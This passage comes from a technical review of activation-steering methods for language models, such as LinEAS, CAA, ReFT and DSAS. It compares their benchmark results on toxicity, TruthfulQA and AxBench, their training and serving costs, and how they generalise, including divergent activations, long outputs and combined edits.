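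The TruthfulQA experiment shows the same pattern. It paired questions with incorrect answers for the source set and correct answers for the target set. The score was how often the model gave the highest probability to the true option on questions outside the training half. Unedited Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.8%. With 32 samples, Linear-AcT lowered this to 32.2% and cut MMLU accuracy by 15 points, while LinEAS raised it to 40.1% and left MMLU almost unchanged. With 1,024 samples, Linear-AcT reached 42.6%, and LinEAS fell slightly, to 39.6%.

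A developer with a thousand labelled texts may therefore do as well with a formula that runs in seconds as with LinEAS. This may be partly because LinEAS takes gradient steps on small batches, so it never fits all 1,024 values of a coordinate at once, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

### The same methods on AxBench

AxBench tests whether an edit can make Gemma-2 include a given concept in its answers. ReFT's developers helped build the benchmark, and its data suits ReFT. For each concept, a language model writes 144 labelled demonstrations, half with the concept in the response, and no example has a matched counterpart.

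The combined score is the harmonic mean of the grades for concept, instruction-following and fluency, each from 0 to 2, so a single low grade lowers it heavily. Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give 3/(1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5, while grades of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A vector so strong that it turns the answer into nonsense therefore scores 0, even if the answer is about the right concept.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
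|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (rank 1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

ReFT-r1 and difference in means are the most instructive pair to compare, since both learn one direction per concept from labelled examples. ReFT-r1, which trains its direction to make the target responses probable, scores more than twice as high on steering. Yet the two are almost equally good at detecting a concept. Given a random text with the concept and a random text without it, both methods score the first higher about 94% of the time. ITI's classifier direction had the same weakness as difference in means on TruthfulQA,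 where it steered less well than its detection accuracy would suggest.

The sparse autoencoder scores low even though the benchmark favours it. AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of the components that this autoencoder had found in Gemma-2, so every concept on the list has a matching component. But the autoencoder learns those components from unlabelled text, and its training does not reward a component for changing the output in the described way.

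ReFT did badly in the LinEAS experiment, where it lacked target answers, and well on AxBench, where it had target answers but no counterfactuals. I would not conclude more than that from the difference, since the two tests also have different goals. AxBench does not measure MMLU or any other ability outside the steered answers, so it would have shown only part of the damage CAA did in the toxicity experiment. AxBench's original comparison also did not include a transport map, so it does not show how LinEAS would rank there.

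Prompting beat every edit on average, and its lead was largest on the larger model. Later work narrowed the gap with better training objectives such as RePS, but prompting was still ahead on Gemma-3. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues suspect that steering falls short because most methods assume, without testing, that an edit should be fixed, happen in a single step and be the same at every position. They propose a flow-based edit instead. LoReFT's lead over ReFT-r1 fits this diagnosis to some extent, because the value LoReFT writes depends on the input. But LoReFT also has a higher rank, so the table does not show which difference explains its lead.

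Prompting does not always work so well. In the toxicity experiment, asking for non-toxic text raised the share of toxic replies on RTP for all the models in the revised results. Small models may be worse at following instructions about what to avoid than about what to mention.

### What training costs

For a single run on Qwen2.5-7B with 32 sentences per set, the LinEAS team reports these times on one A100 processor:

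| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | 30 |
| ITI | 37 |
| LinEAS, 1,000 steps | 500 |
| LoFIT-RL (oracle) | 27,300 |

Linear-AcT is fast because it uses a formula instead of gradient descent. LinEAS needs about eight minutes and the oracle more than seven and a half hours. If the processor rents for two dollars an hour, Linear-AcT costs less than two cents, LinEAS 28 cents and the oracle about 15 dollars. The team gives no time for ReFT, but the ReFT team needed 18 minutes for a thousand demonstrations, so its cost is probably of the same order of magnitude as LinEAS's.

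These times are for one run, and a developer usually needs several. A method that takes eight minutes and works at the first attempt can therefore take less time overall than one that takes thirty seconds and needs twenty attempts. ITI needed a search to set its strength, and ReFT needed one to set its number of passes. The choice of layer can matter even more. When Rodríguez and colleagues moved the edits of DeepSeek-7B from the attention output to the normalisation layers, ITI and Linear-AcT made the model more toxic than it was without an edit (7.2% and 5.6% on RTP, against 4.3%). LinEAS stayed at 2.3% in both places. With LinEAS on Gemma-2 2B, editing the worse location left almost three times as many toxic replies as editing the better one, but LinEAS never made the model more toxic than it was without an edit.

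*LinEAS* may also need fewer steps than the 1,000 used in the paper. According to the instructions for its code, 50 steps at a higher learning rate give good results for most concepts in image generation.

### What running the edited model costs

Edits that scale and shift each coordinate can cost nothing at run time. Suppose Linear-AcT edits the output of a matrix *W* in an attention layer. For an input *z*, the edited output is

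*ω* ⊙ (*Wz*) + *β*.

A developer can multiply each row of *W* by the matching entry of *ω* in advance and store *β* as a bias, which gives the same result with no separate edit. A similar approach works for LinEAS maps after a normalisation layer, because that layer already multiplies every coordinate by a learned number. Both work only if the edit applies to every token at a fixed strength.

LoReFT's edits stay separate from the model's weights, but they require little arithmetic. At rank 4 and 4,096 dimensions, computing *Rh* and *Wh* and multiplying by *R*ᵀ takes about 49,000 multiplications, so editing ten prompt positions in 32 layers takes about 16 million. A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications to process one token, so the edits for a whole request add about 0.2% of the work for a single token. Prompting has no training cost, but an extra 50-token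 instruction adds the work of 50 tokens to each request, unless the server stores the result and reuses it. Someone who sends millions of requests pays for that work each time.

When one server handles many users with different edits, loading their adapters is a bigger difficulty than the arithmetic. The server first reads the entire prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then decodes the reply one token at a time. Prefill processes many tokens at once, so the time spent loading a user's adapter is spread over all of them. Decoding processes only one new token per user at each step, so loading and applying the adapters takes up a much larger share of the time.

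One solution is to apply the adapter only during prefill and discard it afterwards. An implementation for LoRA and ReFT on vLLM, a program for serving language models, had 1.9 times the throughput of conventional adapters with little loss of performance.

ReFT as published edits only prompt tokens, so it already has this advantage. The results on four-token vectors described earlier suggest that this restriction can also help preserve a model's other abilities, though it may make long answers worse.

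### Can a language model write the missing data?

AxBench's training examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than one cent, and a set for 500 concepts costs less than five dollars. The data costs less than the training, even for an edit that takes a minute to train.

A language model could have written the 32 acceptable continuations that ReFT lacked in the toxicity experiment at a cost of about a fifth of a cent. Many models refuse to write toxic text, but this task would not have required any. So the shortage of demonstrations for a task like this has largely ended.

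Unpaired methods also benefit from easily generated text. To test whether edits can be combined, Rodríguez and colleagues had Gemma-2 27B write 50 sentences about each of five concepts, such as fishing and elephants, and 50 about generic situations. They learned one map per concept on Gemma-2 2B and then applied two maps in succession. With LinEAS, 19% of the resulting stories contained both concepts, compared with 1.3% for Linear-AcT and 17% for a prompt that named both. However, when a model writes both collections, generating paired versions of each sentence instead would take little extra work.

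Having a person check the examples can cost far more than generating them. At 30 seconds each, 144 examples take 72 minutes to check. At 20 dollars an hour, that costs 24 dollars, nearly three thousand times as much as generating the text. Most projects skip the check or let another model do it. This is reasonable for a concept like fishing, where mistakes are obvious and harmless, but less so for medical advice or legal correspondence, where the model that writes the answers may be wrong in ways that only an expert would notice.

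A reviewer reads one answer to check a demonstration but has to compare two texts to check a contrast pair. Counterfactual input pairs need the most checking. A language model can propose what reply an email should get if only its tone had changed, but this proposal is a guess about the mechanism that the pair is supposed to test.

In some fields there is no text to generate. DiMaS uses activations from robot runs whose speed a program measured, and a language model cannot write the activations of a faster run. Generated text may also be a poor substitute for logs of real conversations if the aim is to correct what users complain about, because invented complaints may differ from real ones. In these cases, two sorted collections may be all that a developer can get at a reasonable price, and the methods that need nothing more have their clearest advantage.

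## Do learned edits generalise beyond their training data?

A developer learns an edit from a few dozen or a few thousand texts and then applies it to whatever users write. The edit may work on new prompts of the same kind but still do damage in another domain, break down over a long answer or interfere with a second edit. Researchers have tested all four situations. Most of their experiments change the method and keep the data format, or change both, so they seldom isolate the effect of the format.

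### New prompts of the same kind

The closest thing to a controlled test of data format is *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which compares CAA vectors from seven types of training prompt on 36 sets of two-choice questions. It uses Llama 2 7B Chat and the same averaging throughout. Some prompts end with an answer, as in the original CAA, and others stop before it. Some also include an instruction or five examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet Braun and colleagues found that no prompt type steered systematically better than the others. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one prompt type also tended to be hard with another, so the choice of behaviour seems to matter more than the form of the prompt.

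However, all seven types are contrast pairs. No study found so far trains one method on matched and unmatched versions of the same texts and compares how well the edits generalise, so whether pairing itself improves generalisation is an open question. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) instead compares different methods on the same contrast pairs. Even on ideal data, where one constant vector separates every pair, the methods can return different vectors, including one that points in roughly the right direction but is much too short.

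Testing whether pairing matters requires a method whose result depends on how the texts are matched. Shuffling the pairs doesn't change CAA's vector, and LinEAS discards the pairing when it sorts its values. But someone could fit Linear-AcT's line for each coordinate twice, once with the texts' true pairs and once with values matched by rank, and then compare the two edits on new prompts.

Changing the training procedure can help even when the data stays the same. Deng, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Learning Distribution-Wise Control in Representation Space for Language Models*, compared LoReFT with a noisy version, D-ReFT, on the same sets of demonstrations. LoReFT writes a single learned value into its subspace, whereas D-ReFT learns a distribution and draws the value from it:

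Φ(*h*) = *h* + *R*ᵀ(μ + σ ⊙ ε − *Rh*).

Two small networks compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ from *h*, and ε is random noise drawn anew at each training step. If μ is 1.5 and σ is 0.2, the value written might be 1.4 at one step and 1.8 at the next. Training therefore favours values whose neighbours also lead to the target answer.

Using D-ReFT in the first quarter of Llama-3 8B's layers and LoReFT in the rest gave an average score of 89.1% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 86.6% for LoReFT alone. Using D-ReFT in every layer gave only 85.1%, which Deng and colleagues attribute to too much randomness during training. They also randomly deleted non-arithmetic words from the arithmetic test problems. With fewer than eight words missing, D-ReFT's accuracy stayed stable while LoReFT's fell by about 30%. Replacing words with synonyms or translating the problems into another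 language and back had been too mild to show a difference between the two methods.

*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering* (Bao, 2026) reports that Concept DAS, which learns edits from counterfactual inputs, generalised from red-teaming prompts, which try to provoke unwanted behaviour, to unseen prompts of that kind and to the behaviour's true trigger. This is consistent with the idea that swaps between matched inputs find what the model uses. However, the result doesn't show that the matching was responsible, because there was no comparison with a version trained on unmatched inputs.

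### Few samples and long training

On Qwen2.5-7B, LinEAS learns about 200,000 parameters from 64 sentences, so it can easily overfit. Rodríguez and colleagues found that 100 training steps reduced toxicity only mildly and 1,000 steps worked well, but 10,000 steps gradually worsened perplexity and MMLU accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. They drew similar conclusions from an experiment with 1,024 sentences per set, so the small sample may not be the only cause. After 1,000 steps, the sparse edits described earlier did better than full ones on both perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

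Classifiers can overfit small samples even when training is short. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 32 sentences from any other 32, even with random labels, so high accuracy on the training sentences means very little. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), which uses classifiers to set the strength of an edit, therefore reduces the activations to five principal components before training the classifiers.

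More data can also make strong edits less damaging to text quality. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes an experiment with steering vectors built from different numbers of contrastive examples and applied at strengths from 1 to 10. Vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths. With more examples, performance kept improving at higher strengths, and text quality collapsed at a higher strength than with few examples. A likely reason is that averaging over more examples leaves less noise in the vector, so scaling it up adds less noise to the activation.

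### Activations outside the normal range

An edit can produce activations that the frozen network would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call these activations divergent in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Later layers learned to process natural activations, so they can respond unpredictably to divergent ones.

Even swapping activation values between two ordinary inputs can cause divergence. Suppose all activations of one class lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of this kind produce divergence for almost any shape, except a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also measured edited activations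 from three common methods: patching with a difference in means, reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the edited activations lay further from the natural ones than two natural samples lay from each other.

Adding a vector can also change an activation's length. For example, adding (3, 0) to (3, 4) increases the length from 5 to 7.2. *Spherical Steering* avoids this by rotating the activation instead, and reports gains of 10% over addition on TruthfulQA and two other multiple-choice tests. Keeping the length constant removes only one kind of divergence, since an activation of normal length can still point in an unnatural direction.

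Divergence is harmless if it doesn't change what the rest of the network computes. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two coordinates, changing them from (2, 3) to (12, −7) has no effect. Changing a value from 1 to 20 also has no effect if the layer uses only its sign.

Divergence becomes misleading when the edit works through a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive, like the silent pathways that Makelov and colleagues described for DAS. Grant and colleagues show that adding a difference in means can do the same. Their example has a four-dimensional activation and three units:

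- *u*₁ = max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
- *u*₂ = max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5)
- *u*₃ = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive and B otherwise. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates *u*₁, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates *u*₂. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), and neither activates any unit.

The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers A. But the positive score comes entirely from *u*₃, which no natural input activates. The edit therefore produces the intended answer without reproducing the way the network recognises A, and checking only the answer would not reveal this.

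The edit can also cause a failure that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, there is a third answer, C, and a number *v* from the context also affects the output. An unedited B activation leads to C only if *v* is above 1.25, but after the edit any *v* above 0.75 is enough. Tests with low values of *v* would all pass, yet the model would give the wrong answer at *v* = 1. Grant and colleagues point out that finding every such failure would require testing all possible contexts. These failures matter more to a developer than the misleading explanation, because users will supply contexts that nobody tested.

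The proposed remedy adds a term to the DAS loss that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. For each swap, the method averages natural activations that already have the values the swap should produce. To give the base input "4+2+8=" a partial sum of 12, for example, it can average activations from "5+7+8=" and "10+2+8=". The new term penalises the distance and the angle between the edited activation and this average. In the earlier price-range experiment, giving the term a small weight reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

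Grant and colleagues then tested generalisation on synthetic data with ten classes, learning the swap on one group of classes and evaluating it on another. Training on a modified version of the new term alone gave better results on the unseen group than training on the usual DAS loss. In a regression over 30 observations, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the unseen group, and more divergence predicted lower accuracy. Both versions relied on a causal model to specify the swaps, so the choice of loss explains the improvement better than the data format does.

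Their own three-unit network shows a weakness in the remedy. The average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units are zero, so the network answers B. An activation can therefore lie exactly between two natural examples of a class without producing that class's behaviour. Grant and colleagues also stress that reducing divergence lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

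### Other domains

A toxicity edit also changes the model's answers about physics or cooking, where there is nothing to correct. Most methods apply the same strength everywhere, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing it as ad hoc tuning. DSAS instead keeps an existing edit *T* and varies its strength from token to token. In its basic version, each layer has a classifier that separates the source texts from a control set, which contains texts the edit should leave alone. If the classifier gives an activation *h* the probability *g* of belonging to the source set, the edited activation is

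(1 − *g*)*h* + *gT*(*h*).

A token with *g* = 0.9 gets nearly the full edit, and a token with *g* = 0.05 hardly changes.

The DSAS team trained on 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic and 32 control sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, and tested on the harder TET prompts. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies without and with DSAS.

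| Edit | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |

DSAS helped in all nine comparisons. The absolute figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the strengths using the test results, but it did so for every method. All rows also used the same data format, apart from the extra control set that DSAS needs.

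Here CAA again learned from unmatched sentences, as it did in the LinEAS toxicity experiment, where it collapsed. This time it left slightly fewer toxic replies than LinEAS on Qwen2.5 7B and kept an MMLU accuracy of 73.1%. The earlier experiment used a fixed strength and edited the residual stream instead of the attention output, and those choices probably did more damage than the lack of pairs.

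Another experiment used edits trained to steer a model away from bananas, an inoffensive substitute for toxic content. Without DSAS, the edits also disrupted a fairy tale unrelated to fruit. CAA continued it with a remark about creating an instance of a "User" class, and ITI also switched to programming. With DSAS, all three methods continued the story, even at twice the strength. The control sentences closely matched the banana sentences. For example, one gave the scientific name of the domestic cat where its counterpart gave that of the banana plant. Such matching should keep a classifier from relying on sentence structure, but the team did not compare it with unmatched controls.

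Some inputs to DSAS resemble neither of its training sets. Dalili and colleagues handle this case with a separate gate, which scores how unusual a prompt is by comparing its activation with a reference set of familiar prompts. The edit keeps its full strength up to a chosen percentile, then weakens steadily, reaching zero when the prompt is more unusual than every reference prompt. This protects unrelated tasks, but an unusual toxic prompt may get no correction.

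### Long outputs

Many steering experiments score a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. In a long answer, small errors can accumulate, because an edit may act on every new token and each new token also depends on earlier ones that the edit influenced.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) limits the steering strength separately for each token and layer. The method estimates the distribution of activations from prompts on which the model already shows the wanted behaviour. It then adds the largest multiple of the steering vector that keeps the edited activation within the range containing 95% of those activations.

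Suppose the range along one coordinate is 3 to 7 and the steering vector adds 4. An activation at 1 gets a strength of 1.5, which moves it to 7, while an activation at 6 gets only 0.25. In several dimensions, moving along the vector may miss the range, in which case the method stops at the closest point. It measures distance after reducing the activations to a few principal components, and it accounts for the activations varying more in some directions than in others.

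Vogels and colleagues deliberately use unpaired sets. Attaching two different answers to each question would produce more pairs from the same data, but the activations would come from answer tokens, which may be distributed differently from the prompt tokens that the method edits. This argument is plausible, but they did not test a version built from answer pairs.

They compared their method with CAA and with MERA, which moves an activation along the steering vector only until it passes a threshold. Their score is 1 if the edit produces the wanted behaviour in every answer that lacked it, 0 if it changes nothing, and −1 if it removes the behaviour from every answer that had it. The table shows the results on refusals, first for single-token answers and then for free text.

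| Model | Method | Single token | Free text | Perplexity of free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | In-Distribution Steering | 1.00 | 0.92 | 7.9 |
| | MERA | 1.00 | 0.01 | 18.1 |
| | CAA, strength 1 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | In-Distribution Steering | −0.19 | 0.86 | 5.4 |
| | MERA | 0.50 | −1.00 | 27.5 |
| | CAA, strength 1 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 5.0 |

MERA scored perfectly on single tokens but collapsed in free text, while CAA did much better in free text than its single-token score suggested. Across three free-text datasets, In-Distribution Steering had the best average score on each of the six models tested, though CAA at strength 1 had a lower average perplexity on all six.

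Vogels and colleagues blame MERA's collapse on excessive steering strength. On refusals with Gemma-2 2B, MERA's average strength was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for their own method. But their method averaged 0.33 on another dataset without collapsing, so how much is excessive depends on the task. They also calibrated MERA's threshold on spam messages, which may have put it at a disadvantage on other data. All the methods used the same steering vectors, so the data format cannot explain these differences.

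Another way to protect long answers is to monitor the output. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* compares the edited and unedited probabilities for the next token at each step, and progressively weakens the edit if the edited output looks implausible. This method needs no extra dataset and raised accuracy by up to 6.5% over the methods it was compared with.

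LoReFT edits only the prompt, so its influence may fade over long answers, as its weaker arithmetic results suggest. D-ReFT, which adds noise, raised Llama-3 8B's average from 76.6% to 77.4% on tests that require a worked solution. This gain was smaller than on the commonsense tests, where the model only has to select an answer. The best amount of noise at run time depends on the task. Increasing it from zero to twice the training level lowered D-ReFT's arithmetic score from 79.2 to 75.2 but raised its instruction-following score from 80.1 to 85.9.

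### Two edits at once

Two edits that work separately may not work together, because the first changes the activations that the second receives. Suppose a coordinate has the values 0, 1 and 2 in the source texts. One map, 2*a* + 3, moves them to 3, 5 and 7 for the concept "fishing". Another, 2*a* − 3, moves them to −3, −1 and 1 for "elephant". Applying the fishing map first and the elephant map second gives 4*a* + 3, or 3, 7 and 11. The reverse order gives 4*a* − 3, or −3, 1 and 5. The order changes the result, and in both cases the values are spread twice as widely as in either target set.

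In the composition test described earlier, from the first version of the LinEAS paper, Rodríguez and colleagues also measured how well the maps worked alone. They had the edited Gemma-2 2B continue "Once upon a time", and another language model judged which concepts appeared.

| | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Prompt naming both concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map: its concept appears | 82% | 73% | – |
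| Two maps: either concept appears | 17% | 52% | 39% |
| Two maps: both concepts appear | 1.3% | 19% | 17% |

The 73% is for LinEAS without its sparsity penalty. Linear-AcT was better with a single concept but almost useless with two, so success with one edit is weak evidence that it will combine well with others. Both methods learned from the same unpaired sets, so the data format doesn't explain the gap. Sparsity can help because two maps interfere less when they change different coordinates, but it explains only a small part of the difference, because LinEAS still produced both concepts in 16% of outputs without it. Most of the advantage must therefore come from training all layers together. LinEAS's lead over prompting is much less certain, since its 19% comes from the best of several sparsity settings and the 16% without sparsity is slightly below the prompt's score.

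Rodríguez and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which van der Weij and colleagues had only limited success combining CAA-style vectors, which are built from contrast pairs, for traits such as agreeableness and wealth-seeking. That study and the LinEAS test used different traits and models, so their results cannot be used to rank the data formats.
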